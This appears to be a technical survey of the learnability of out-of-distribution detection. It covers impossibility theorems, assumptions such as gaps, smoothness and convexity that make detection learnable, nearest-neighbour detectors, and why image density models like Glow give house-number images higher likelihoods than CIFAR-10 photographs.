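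Under AUROC, learning fails because the same ID distribution can occur with different OOD distributions. Suppose the ID inputs are uniform on [0,2] and the OOD inputs are uniform on either [1,3] or [−1,1]. The best AUROC against either OOD distribution is 0.875. An equal mixture of the two is uniform on [−1,3], and the best AUROC against it is only 0.75. A score's AUROC against the mixture is the average of its AUROCs against the two parts, so every score averages at most 0.75 over them and falls at least 0.125 short of the best against one of them. The ID samples come from the same distribution in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to tell which OOD distribution it will face.

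### Impossibility when the distributions overlap

Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable under risk in the total space, which contains every domain. Their proof needs only one input x that some hypothesis accepts and another rejects. Suppose the in-distribution p and the OOD distribution q both put all their mass on x. Accepting x is best if 10% of inputs are OOD, and rejecting it is best if 90% are. The training data consist of copies of x in both cases, so a learner cannot use them to tell which case it faces.

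This proof has little bearing on practice, because nobody would expect a detector to work when p and q are identical. A related result covers partial overlap. Detection is not learnable if the domain space contains even one overlapping pair of ID and OOD distributions, and some hypotheses bring ID error arbitrarily close to zero while others do the same for OOD error. With one ID class, a neural network can reach zero ID error by accepting everything and zero OOD error by rejecting everything. If several ID classes overlap each other, no hypothesis has zero ID error. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is then sometimes learnable despite overlap between ID and OOD data.

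Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that small errors in an estimated density can make detection fail even when the in-distribution and OOD distributions do not overlap.

### Impossibility when the supports are disjoint

If p and q have disjoint supports, a detector that accepts exactly the support of p makes no errors. Fang and colleagues show that learning can still fail. Their theorem uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a hypothesis space is. It is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

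Suppose each hypothesis accepts a single interval on a line. Intervals can divide two points in all four ways, but no interval can accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2. In ordinary two-class classification, where the training data include both classes, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability.

It gives no such guarantee here. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable across all pairs with disjoint supports if three conditions hold:

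- the VC dimension is finite;
- for every input, some hypothesis rejects it;
- there is no upper limit on how many inputs a hypothesis can accept.

The proof takes a set of inputs larger than the VC dimension, all of which one hypothesis accepts. This set can be split into two groups in a way that no hypothesis can produce, and the proof places the ID data in one group and the OOD data in the other. For example, if the hypotheses are intervals, the ID inputs could be 0 and 2 with equal probability, and the OOD input could always be 1. The interval [0,2] has zero ID error, and an interval that contains only 0 has zero OOD error, but no interval achieves both. At π = 0.5 the lowest risk is 0.25, so the linear condition fails again.

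The difficulty in this proof comes from the hypothesis space, since a detector that could accept 0 and 2 separately would make no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) raise this objection in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, then prove that allowing every possible accepted region does not solve the problem, because any finite ID sample is consistent with many different pairs of distributions. Even if π is known, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below π(1 − π) for all disjoint pairs. At π = 0.1 this limit is 0.09, while accepting every input, which requires no training, gives a risk of 0.10.

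### Domain spaces in which detection is learnable

Learning becomes possible if the input space is finite. Suppose a form has ten yes-or-no questions, so it can be completed in 1,024 ways, and the ID data contain only 500 of these, all equally likely. A detector can accept the completed forms in its training set and reject all others. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, it never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarm rate is the share of the ID distribution missing from the training set. This is about 5% after 1,500 samples and goes to zero as the sample grows.

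Fang and colleagues prove a result for one ID class and a finite input space, assuming that one hypothesis accepts every input and that at least one hypothesis rejects any given input. Detection is then learnable for all disjoint pairs of ID and OOD distributions if and only if, for every nonempty set of inputs, some hypothesis accepts exactly that set. Under AUROC, with a comparably flexible set of scores, the corresponding condition is that for each pair, some available score separates the two distributions perfectly.

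Another restriction is to allow only finitely many ID distributions. In a bounded input space, Fang and colleagues find that detection is then learnable under risk exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution and any tolerance, a single hypothesis must come within that tolerance of both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error for every OOD distribution that can occur with that ID distribution. Suppose the possible ID distributions are uniform on [0,2] and on [10,12], and OOD inputs always lie outside the ID interval. The condition then holds for a hypothesis space that includes both intervals, because the algorithm only has to identify which interval the samples come from. The condition would fail if a uniform OOD distribution on [1,3] could also occur with the ID distribution on [0,2].

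The excess risk can fall as fast as 1/√(n^(1−θ)), up to a constant factor, for any θ between 0 and 1. This is slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. With θ = 0.1, halving the bound takes about 4.7 times as many samples, instead of four times.

Fang and colleagues consider this setting realistic because researchers have only finitely many ID datasets. But the theorem assumes that the algorithm can use a complete list of the possible distributions, and a dataset is only a sample from one distribution. The designer of the age-guessing app, for example, has one collection of face photographs and no such list.

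The density-based space instead limits how concentrated the data can be by requiring an equal mixture of p and q to have a density between 1/b and b, for some fixed b, throughout an input space of finite volume. Detection is then learnable at the same rate if some hypothesis has zero risk in every domain and the hypothesis space has finite Natarajan dimension, the multiclass counterpart of VC dimension.

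Suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0,1] except for a gap of length 0.1 at an unknown position, and OOD inputs are uniform inside the gap. The mixture has density 0.56 outside the gap and 5 inside it, so b = 5 is large enough. With 100 ID samples, neighbouring samples are about 0.009 apart on average. The probability that the samples leave another empty stretch as long as the gap is less than one in a thousand. A detector that rejects inputs in the longest empty stretch will therefore almost always catch every OOD input, with a false alarm rate of about 2%.

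Without a limit on density, the gap could be 0.001 long and would be indistinguishable from the ordinary spaces between samples. Garov and Chaudhuri shrink the gap to a single point, which gives a hypothesis space of VC dimension 1. They use this example to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the VC dimension is finite and some hypothesis has zero risk.

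The density condition is very restrictive. When p and q don't overlap, q must cover everything that p leaves empty. The age-guessing app would violate it if the OOD images could all be dolls or all be mountains, because either kind alone leaves most of the space of possible images empty.

### Neural networks and transformers

In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Fang and colleagues combine the results above to show that, for these networks, some network size makes detection learnable for all disjoint pairs if and only if the input space is finite. A network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension, so the impossibility theorem applies when the input space is infinite. When the input space is finite, a large enough network can represent every possible accepted region. This if-and-only-if result assumes that the loss for rejecting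 an ID input is at least as large as the loss for giving it the wrong class label. It also holds for detectors that apply a threshold to MSP or to the energy score.

Fang and colleagues regard this as theoretical support for those scores. The support is weak, because the theorem is about what some algorithm could do with a network of the right size, and it does not imply that ordinary classifier training finds a suitable network. Even with the best possible classifier for the two Gaussian classes, MSP scored an input at 10 as more like ID data than an input at 0.

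Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, extend the result to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. They reach the same condition, a finite input space, and give two transformer sizes that they claim are sufficient. One is for a narrow transformer, whose number of layers can grow as (1/δ)^d, where d is the number of values in an input and δ is a small positive number. For δ = 0.1 and an input of 32 values, this factor is 10³².

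The other has only two layers, and its width does not depend on the number of possible inputs. This is hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' argument, since a network of fixed size can't represent every accepted region once the input space is large enough.

Zhou and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that a transformer of limited size can learn detection. It has the form (1 − e) raised to the power (K + 1)^(n+1), where K is the number of classes, n here is the number of possible inputs, and e is an approximation error that shrinks as the transformer grows. With 10 classes and 100 possible inputs, the exponent is about 10¹⁰⁵, so the bound is practically zero unless e is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁰⁵.

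The paper acknowledges a gap between these theorems and real training. Real ID and OOD data may overlap, and the usual training loss does not penalise a network for accepting OOD inputs. The paper connects the second problem to the theorem's assumption about costs. But that assumption concerns false alarms, and a loss that simply counts errors already satisfies it, so it doesn't imply that training needs a penalty for accepting OOD inputs.

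GROD adds a penalty to the training loss and fine-tunes a transformer on synthetic outliers placed just beyond the edges of the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, its average FPR95 is 18.85%, compared with 24.28% for the best of eight other methods. This practical improvement depends on a guess about where OOD inputs lie, which the learnability theorem does not specify.

### What a finite input space means for images

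Every space of digital images is finite. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. The theorem implies that detection is learnable for every pair of disjoint distributions on this space if the network is large enough.

This guarantee is useless for images because there are so many possible ones. Suppose the ID data are a random half of all possible images and the OOD data are the other half. A training set then gives almost no information about images outside it, and no rule does much better than guessing on those images. An algorithm would have to see a large share of all possible images to do well overall. A detector that memorised the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would reject practically every new photograph.

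The network would also be impossibly large. With one ID class, it must be able to represent any set of images as the accepted region, and N possible images give 2^N such sets. A network with W parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32W) settings, so it would need at least N/32 parameters, which is more than 10⁷³⁹⁶.

Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorem for AUROC leads to a similar conclusion. Let d be the VC dimension of the pairwise comparisons between inputs that a set of scores can make. If every input is ranked below all others by some score in the set, no algorithm can learn detection for all disjoint pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions once the number of possible inputs reaches (28d + 14) log(14d + 7). For 32 × 32 images, this rules out every such set with d below about 10⁷³⁹⁰, so the impossibility result applies to any network that anyone could build, even though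 the input space is finite.

Assuming a finite input space is therefore meaningful for a short form but has no practical value for photographs. A practitioner needs some reason to treat an unseen face as similar to those in the training set. The theorem for finite spaces provides none because it treats all inputs as unrelated.

### Whether a universal detector is possible

Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work in all settings, and that different settings need different algorithms. Zhou and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. The table shows FPR95 for four of the methods they tested, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. ViM is a score that combines features and logits, while NPOS, CIDER and GROD change how the network trains.

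| OOD images | ViM | NPOS | CIDER | GROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4% | 47.6% | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.5% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 55.3% | 45.2% | 56.8% | 39.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.9% | 11.9% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Textures | 0.0% | 14.3% | 16.5% | 0.6% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.5% | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.5% |

Each method has the lowest error on at least one collection. ViM detects almost every texture but misses more than half of the handwritten digits, which people would easily tell apart from CIFAR-100's photographs.

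The theorems concern the worst case over a whole domain space, so they don't explain these numbers, and a detector that did well on all six collections would not contradict them. Unlike the calculations for Gaussian classes, they also don't identify the OOD data on which a given score will fail.

Garov and Chaudhuri call the earlier results "highly pessimistic", given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They object to two requirements. First, Fang and colleagues require one algorithm output to be close to optimal for every π, although detection can be learnable with a known π even when the supports overlap. Second, the definition requires one sample size to suffice for every domain, although some domains may need more data than others. But Garov and Chaudhuri's own impossibility result for disjoint supports holds without these two requirements, so they don't dispute that a universal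 detector is impossible. They suggest that practical methods succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the general theorems don't assume.

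## Gaps, smoothness and convexity: assumptions that make detection learnable

In the impossibility proof for disjoint supports, OOD inputs can lie in any region that the ID sample misses, however small. Garov and Chaudhuri ask which simple properties of the two distributions would rule this out and make detection learnable. They consider a gap between the supports, smooth densities and a convex ID support. They treat all ID data as one class and study only pairs of ID and OOD distributions that some detector could separate perfectly. For such pairs, a low total risk requires both error rates to be low, so whether detection is learnable doesn't depend on knowing π.

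### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Garov and Chaudhuri call Fang and colleagues' standard uniform learnability, under which one sample size works for every pair in the domain space. In the non-uniform version, the algorithm may keep drawing ID samples until some condition is met, so the number of samples can depend on the distribution. The algorithm must eventually stop, and with high probability its detector's risk must be within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible risk.

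Suppose again that the inputs are completed forms, but now a form can have any number of questions. If the ID data consist of m different forms, all equally likely, a detector that accepts only the forms in its training set needs about 3m samples for a false alarm rate of 5%. Since m has no upper limit, no single sample size is always enough. But the algorithm can draw fresh ID samples, check what share of them the detector would reject, and stop once that share is small. Detection is then learnable non-uniformly but not uniformly. The user gets a guarantee about the finished detector, but can't say beforehand how much data it will take.

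### Accepting only inputs that cannot be OOD

Garov and Chaudhuri build most of their algorithms from one procedure. Given an ID sample, the procedure considers every pair of distributions in the domain space whose ID support contains the sample. It rejects an input that lies in the OOD support of any of these pairs and accepts all other inputs.

The true pair is always among those considered, so the detector never accepts an OOD input. It can only make false alarms, and these become rare if the accepted region grows to cover nearly all the ID data. If the false alarm rate goes to zero for every pair in the domain space, detection is at least non-uniformly learnable, because the algorithm can use fresh ID samples to decide when to stop.

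If the designer assumes only that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, any input outside the training set could be OOD, so the procedure accepts only the training examples. With continuous ID data, it rejects practically every new input.

No other algorithm can do much better. Suppose ID inputs are uniform on [0,1] and an algorithm stops after n samples. If we remove an interval much shorter than 1/n around a point y from the ID distribution and let every OOD input equal y, the samples will very probably look the same as before, so the algorithm will accept y about as often as before. Garov and Chaudhuri use this argument to prove a lower bound of π(1 − π) on the expected risk, which holds even if there is no limit on how many samples the algorithm may draw.

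Counting both errors on the same pair gives a slightly stronger bound. Let a be the probability that the algorithm accepts y, averaged over all positions of y. Its average risk is then about πa + (1 − π)(1 − a), which is at least the smaller of π and 1 − π. At π = 0.1, the risk is therefore at least 0.10 for some position of the hole, and a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 0.10.

Each pair in this construction has a perfect detector, which accepts everything except one point. These detectors form the class that refutes Fang and colleagues' conjecture. The class has VC dimension 1 because its detectors can reject either of two given points but not both at once.

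### A gap of known width

Suppose the designer knows that every OOD input lies more than a distance τ from the ID support. The detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example without accepting any OOD input. As the sample grows, the accepted region covers more of the ID data, so detection is non-uniformly learnable.

It is uniformly learnable if the designer also knows an upper limit on the diameter of the ID support. Without that limit, the ID data could be scattered over any number of distant places. For example, 2N of 3N points, all more than τ apart, could be ID and the other N OOD. After N samples, at least half of the ID points remain unseen, and a detector cannot tell them from the OOD points. Garov and Chaudhuri show that the expected risk is then at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2 in the worst case.

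With a limit on the diameter, they divide the space into cells of diameter τ. One training example in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell, so a false alarm can occur only in a cell without any. A cell with ID probability u stays empty through n samples with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, and u(1 − u)ⁿ is at most 1/(e·n), where e ≈ 2.718. The expected false alarm rate is therefore at most

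number of cells / (e × number of samples).

Suppose the ID data lie in a cube with sides of length 10 and the gap is 1. In d dimensions, a cubic cell of diameter 1 has sides of length 1/√d, so the number of cells needed to cover the cube grows extremely fast with d.

| Dimension d | Cells | Samples that guarantee an expected false alarm rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 2 | 225 | 1,700 |
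| 3 | 5,832 | 43,000 |
| 5 | 6.4 million | 47 million |
| 10 | about 10¹⁵ | about 8 × 10¹⁵ |

These figures are pessimistic, because a ball of radius 1 covers more than one cell. But in ten dimensions the ball's volume is only 2.55, and the cube's is 10¹⁰. If the ID data fill the cube evenly, the detector needs at least 3.7 billion training examples to cover 95% of it, even if they are perfectly spaced.

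A better algorithm wouldn't solve this problem. The ten-dimensional cube can hold a grid of 10¹⁰ points more than 1 apart, so the argument with 3N points applies to any sample of up to 3.3 billion. At π = 0.1, no algorithm then has a lower worst-case risk than accepting everything.

### Data that occupy few dimensions

Only cells that contain ID data affect how many samples are needed. Suppose the ID data lie on a flat 10 × 10 square inside the 3,072-dimensional space of small colour images. Distances within the square are the same as in a plane, so 225 cells still cover it and 1,700 samples are still enough. The detector needs no information about where the square is or whether the data are flat. Much the same is true of a curved surface. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the number of dimensions in which the ID data vary, not on the number of pixels.

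That number still has to be small. At 20 dimensions, the same cube and gap give about 10³³ cells. The data must also lie very close to the surface, because small deviations add up over many dimensions. If each of the 3,072 coordinates has random noise with standard deviation 0.01, two images at the same place on the square are typically 0.78 apart, which is most of the gap. At 0.014, they are about 1.1 apart, so the detector rejects practically every new ID input.

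The width of the gap relative to the ID data can matter more than the dimension. If the ID data form 100 equally common clusters, each with a diameter smaller than τ, a single example covers a whole cluster. About 300 samples then give a false alarm rate of 5% in any number of dimensions. A detector would therefore need few samples if a network's features formed tight, well-separated clusters, provided that OOD inputs don't land inside them.

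The designer also has to know τ, which depends on the OOD data. For the age-guessing app, the gap might be wide for mountains and very narrow for realistic dolls. Guessing τ too high makes the detector accept OOD inputs, but halving it to be safe multiplies the number of cells by about 2^d.

### Smooth densities

Near OOD data may leave no gap of known width. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a limit on how quickly a density can change will serve instead. A density f is Hölder continuous, with constants C and γ, if

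|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ

for all x and y. With γ = 1, this means that the density has a slope of at most C.

Suppose the ID density p is smooth in this sense. It is zero at every OOD input, because the supports are disjoint, and it can't rise quickly from there. Any input where p is at least h must therefore be at least (h/C)^(1/γ) away from the nearest OOD input. For example, let p rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then fall linearly to 0 at x = 2, so that C = γ = 1. OOD inputs may lie immediately outside [0, 2]. A detector that accepts only inputs where p is at least 0.2 accepts the interval [0.2, 1.8], which is at least 0.2 away from any OOD input. Its false alarm rate is only 4%. The algorithm estimates p by counting the samples in each cell and accepts the cells with enough samples.

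If instead the OOD density q is smooth, it is zero at every ID input and at most C·t^γ within distance t of an ID input. Small cells around the training examples therefore contain very little OOD probability. The detector accepts every cell that contains a training example, so its miss rate shrinks as the cells get smaller.

In both cases detection is non-uniformly learnable, and it is uniformly learnable if the diameter of the ID support has a known upper bound. But the cells have to be much smaller than with a gap of 1. Suppose C = γ = 1 and each error rate can be at most 5%. When the ID data lie in an interval of length 10, the argument for smooth q requires cells of length 0.005 and about 15,000 samples, compared with 74 samples with the gap. In a square with sides of length 10, it requires about six billion samples, compared with 1,700.

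Garov and Chaudhuri remark that most standard distributions, including the Gaussian, satisfy the smoothness assumption for suitable parameters. The theorem still doesn't apply to the Gaussian, because its support is the whole space and no OOD distribution can be disjoint from it. Data on a thin surface have no density in the full space, so they don't have a smooth p, and only the version with a smooth q can apply.

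### Convex supports

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the designer knows that the ID support is convex, the detector can accept the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull lies inside the ID support, so the detector never accepts an OOD input.

On a line, the convex hull of the examples is the interval from the smallest to the largest. Given n examples, a new ID input falls outside this interval with probability at most 2/(n + 1), so 39 examples give an expected false alarm rate of at most 5%. The bound holds for every distribution, so detection is uniformly learnable.

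This fails in two or more dimensions. Garov and Chaudhuri spread nearly all of the ID probability evenly around a circle and the rest over the disc inside. The hull of a finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it leaves out almost all of the ID data however many samples there are. Other algorithms fail too, because a straight cut might remove a short arc from the ID support, and the OOD data might lie on that arc. This is the same problem as the hole in [0,1], and it gives the same lower bound of π(1 − π).

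Requiring the ID distribution to have a density removes the problem, because the boundary of a convex set has no volume and therefore no probability. The hull then eventually covers nearly all the ID data. But the probability can still lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so detection is only non-uniformly learnable.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable | What the detector accepts |
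|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | no | no | – |
| Gap of known width τ | yes | if the ID diameter has a known limit | balls of radius τ around the examples |
| Disjoint supports, smooth p | yes | if the ID diameter has a known limit | cells with enough examples |
| Disjoint supports, smooth q | yes | if the ID diameter has a known limit | small cells with any example |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | no, except on a line | no, except on a line | convex hull of the examples |
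| The same, and p is a density | yes | no, except on a line | convex hull of the examples |

The convex hull is of little use in high dimensions, even when the theorem applies. For data spread evenly over a disc, between 500 and 600 samples are enough for a 5% false alarm rate. In a 100-dimensional ball, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, and a new input is outside the hull unless some example lies beyond it in the same direction. For practically every new input, a given example has a chance of less than 10⁻³⁵ of doing so. Even with a billion billion examples, the detector would reject almost every new input. Convexity is also implausible for raw images, since averaging two photographs of faces pixel by pixel gives a double exposure that no camera would normally produce.

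### Learning from positive examples only

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) points out that OOD detection with one ID class can be viewed as learning from positive examples, a problem computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. The algorithm is given a class of possible regions and samples only from inside the true one, and has to label inputs from both inside and outside it. Leslie Valiant, who introduced the PAC model, remarked in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants, but less so that of non-elephants.

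The standard algorithm accepts only inputs that lie in the closure, which is the intersection of all regions in the class that contain the sample. Garov and Chaudhuri use this algorithm when OOD inputs can lie anywhere outside the true region. Gereb-Graus had already proved that learning is possible exactly when the class of all finite intersections of the regions has finite VC dimension.

This theorem explains why Fang and colleagues' conjecture failed. The detectors that accept everything except one point have VC dimension 1, but intersecting them can remove any finite set of points, so the VC dimension of the intersections is infinite. Half-planes, the regions that a linear classifier accepts in two dimensions, have VC dimension 3, but their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, so the VC dimension of the intersections is also infinite. A linear boundary in the plane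 therefore can't be learned, in the worst case, from examples of one side alone, although it is easy to learn from examples of both.

The closure may not belong to the original class, so a proper algorithm, which must choose a member of the class, cannot always output it. A designer who commits to one network architecture faces this restriction, because the detector must be a function that the network can compute. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with two possible regions, {0, 1} and {0, 2}. If every sample is 0, the closure is {0}, which is safe. A proper algorithm must also accept either 1 or 2, and all the OOD inputs may lie at the point it chooses.

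A proper algorithm can sometimes avoid this by choosing at random. Suppose the possible regions are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i at least 3, and the sample contains many 1s, many 2s and nothing else. The closure {1, 2} is not in the class, but the algorithm can pick i at random from a thousand values and accept {1, 2, i}. It then accepts any particular OOD input with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

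Ben-David and colleagues prove that proper learning is possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and satisfies a condition called uniform exterior separability. The condition requires that for any η above zero there is a number k, the same for all samples, such that every sample has a list of k regions that all contain it, and no input outside the sample's closure lies in more than a fraction η of them. Some classes can be learned only with random choices. For others, no deterministic rule that always returns a region containing the whole sample works, although fitting the training data is enough in ordinary classification when the VC dimension is finite.

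The random choice protects the detector against OOD data whose distribution doesn't depend on that choice, but not against someone who can test the detector repeatedly, find the extra input it accepts, and then send only that input.

### Nearest-neighbour detectors

The detector for a known gap accepts an input if its nearest training example is within τ, which makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. A detector with a larger k accepts only inputs with several examples nearby, which resembles the algorithm for a smooth p. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply nearest-neighbour detection to network features scaled to length one. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, without assuming a known gap. This controls false alarms but loses the guarantee that the detector rejects every OOD input.

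Sun and colleagues offer a different guarantee, for thresholding the distance s from an input to the k-th nearest of n ID examples. About k/n of the ID probability lies within s of the input, and dividing this by the volume of that region gives an estimate of the density. The proof, which *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) also sets out, uses the fact that vectors of length one with m entries lie on a sphere of dimension m − 1, so the volume is proportional to s^(m−1). Sun and colleagues then assume that OOD features are spread evenly wherever the estimated ID density is below a certain level, and absent elsewhere. Under this assumption, thresholding s gives the same decisions as the best possible rule computed from the estimated densities.

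The theorem is weaker than it sounds. It assumes a flat q, as density thresholds usually do, and places the edge of the OOD region exactly at the detector's cut-off. It also compares the detector with a rule based on estimated densities, without showing that the estimates are close to the true densities, and gives no error rate. With 512 features, a 1% change in distance changes the estimated density by a factor of about 160, so the estimates mean little. The detector uses only their order, which the distances determine.

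The method nevertheless works with few examples. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, FPR95 is 54.7% with the full training set and 54.3% with a random 1% of it, about ten images per class. If the detector had to cover the ID features with small balls, removing 99% of the examples should raise FPR95 substantially.

The choice of k probably explains this. Sun and colleagues use k = 1,000 with the full set, about as many images as one class contains, and k = 10 with the reduced set. In both cases, the score is roughly the distance from an input within which a class's worth of examples lies. This distance is easy to estimate from a small sample, but it describes the ID data only coarsely. With the full training set, the detector misses 11% of textures but 78% of Places scenes, which suggests that many scenes lie no farther from the training features than new ID images do.

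Sun and colleagues argue that their nearest-neighbour score outperforms the Mahalanobis score because it does not assume Gaussian classes. On the same ImageNet network, the Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 87.4%. The advantage does not hold for networks in general, since the nearest-neighbour score did worse on average in Müller and Hein's comparison. Avoiding assumptions about the shape of p helps when the Gaussian model fits badly, but when the model fits well, it can provide information about regions with few examples.

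## Image density models that prefer the wrong images

A density threshold does worse than guessing when OOD inputs lie where p is highest, as with the very narrow normal distribution in the first section. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the same failure with ordinary images. They trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Such models estimate p from examples and can produce new ones. The models gave higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to the photographs in CIFAR-10.

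### The experiment

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image x into a vector z with the same number of values. Training adjusts the network so that z approximately follows a standard normal distribution when x is an ID image. The log-likelihood of an image, which is the logarithm of its estimated density, has two parts:

log p(x) = log p_z(z) + log |det J(x)|.

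Here p_z is the standard normal density. The second part, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around x.

Nalisnick and colleagues report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. FashionMNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing.

| Training data | Test data | Bits per dimension |
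|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| MNIST digits | MNIST digits | 1.262 |

The difference of 1.075 bits per value between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to 3,302 bits over the 3,072 values of a colour image, or about 2,290 nats (the units of the natural logarithm). The model therefore gives a house number a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher than it gives a photograph of the kind it was trained on.

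Like Glow, PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and variational autoencoders, which compress images into a short code, gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. A model trained on SVHN, however, does not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods. The highest likelihoods go to images of one constant colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

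The model generates images that resemble its training data rather than house numbers, even though it assigns house numbers such high densities.

### A case with an exact density

OOD inputs can score higher than ID inputs even when p is known exactly. Suppose ID inputs come from N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions and OOD inputs come from N(0, 0.64·I), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8 in each coordinate. The log density under p is a constant minus half the squared length of the input. The squared length (mean ± standard deviation) is 3,072 ± 78 for ID inputs and 1,966 ± 50 for OOD inputs, so OOD inputs score (3,072 − 1,966)/2 = 553 nats higher on average.

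At a false alarm rate of 5%, a density threshold rejects inputs with squared length above about 3,200. It accepts practically every OOD input, and its AUROC is nearly 0. But a detector that rejects inputs with squared length below 2,500 makes almost no errors of either kind. The best test rejects short vectors because the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) rises with the squared length.

The best possible AUROC from a single coordinate is 0.57, barely better than chance. Over 3,072 coordinates, the small differences add up, making near-perfect separation possible but causing the density threshold to fail almost completely.

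### Lower variance and lower entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues explain their result by approximating the model's log density near the average image x₀. Let g be the slope of the log density at x₀ and C the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½(x − x₀)ᵀC(x − x₀).

If ID and OOD images have the same mean x₀, the slope term averages to zero for both. The average log-likelihood of OOD images then exceeds that of ID images by

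½ · trace[C(Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where Σ_p and Σ_q are the two covariance matrices. Near a peak the log density curves downwards, so C is negative. The difference is then positive if OOD images vary less than ID images. In the Gaussian example C = −I and Σ_q − Σ_p = −0.36·I, which gives ½ × 0.36 × 3,072 = 553 nats, the exact answer.

To apply the formula to images, they trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. This version still favoured SVHN, so the volume term can't be the only cause. Its predicted advantage for SVHN is proportional to

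12.3·a₁² + 6.5·a₂² + 14.5·a₃².

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixels. The a's depend on the network's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN scores at least as high as CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance. They also moved the pixel values of both collections towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose as predicted.

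The approximation is crude because it is accurate only near the average image, a grey blur unlike any real photograph. The final formula also includes only the weights of Glow's colour-mixing steps and omits the neural networks that perform most of the model's computation.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use an exact identity instead. Writing log p as log q minus log(q/p) and averaging over OOD inputs gives

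average of log p over q = −H(q) − KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, which is low when the data are simple and predictable. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With a perfect model, the average score for ID inputs is −H(p). OOD inputs therefore score higher on average whenever q's entropy is lower than p's by more than the divergence. In the Gaussian example, the entropy is 685.5 nats lower and the divergence is 132.5 nats, so OOD inputs score 553 nats higher on average, as before.

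A few extreme cases could skew an average, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a bound from Chebyshev's inequality. If the log-likelihood of a random OOD input minus that of a random ID input has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the OOD input scores higher with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example, this bound is 99.3%, even though Chebyshev's inequality is loose.

The Glow results allow a rough version of this calculation for images. The entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057 bits per dimension, because no model can average fewer bits than the entropy. The CIFAR-10 model uses 2.389 bits for SVHN, so the divergence between SVHN and the model is at least 0.33 bits. It would have to exceed 1.41 bits for SVHN to get a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10. The entropy of CIFAR-10 is unknown, and *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) points out that nobody can check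 whether a trained model is close to the true distribution without knowing that entropy.

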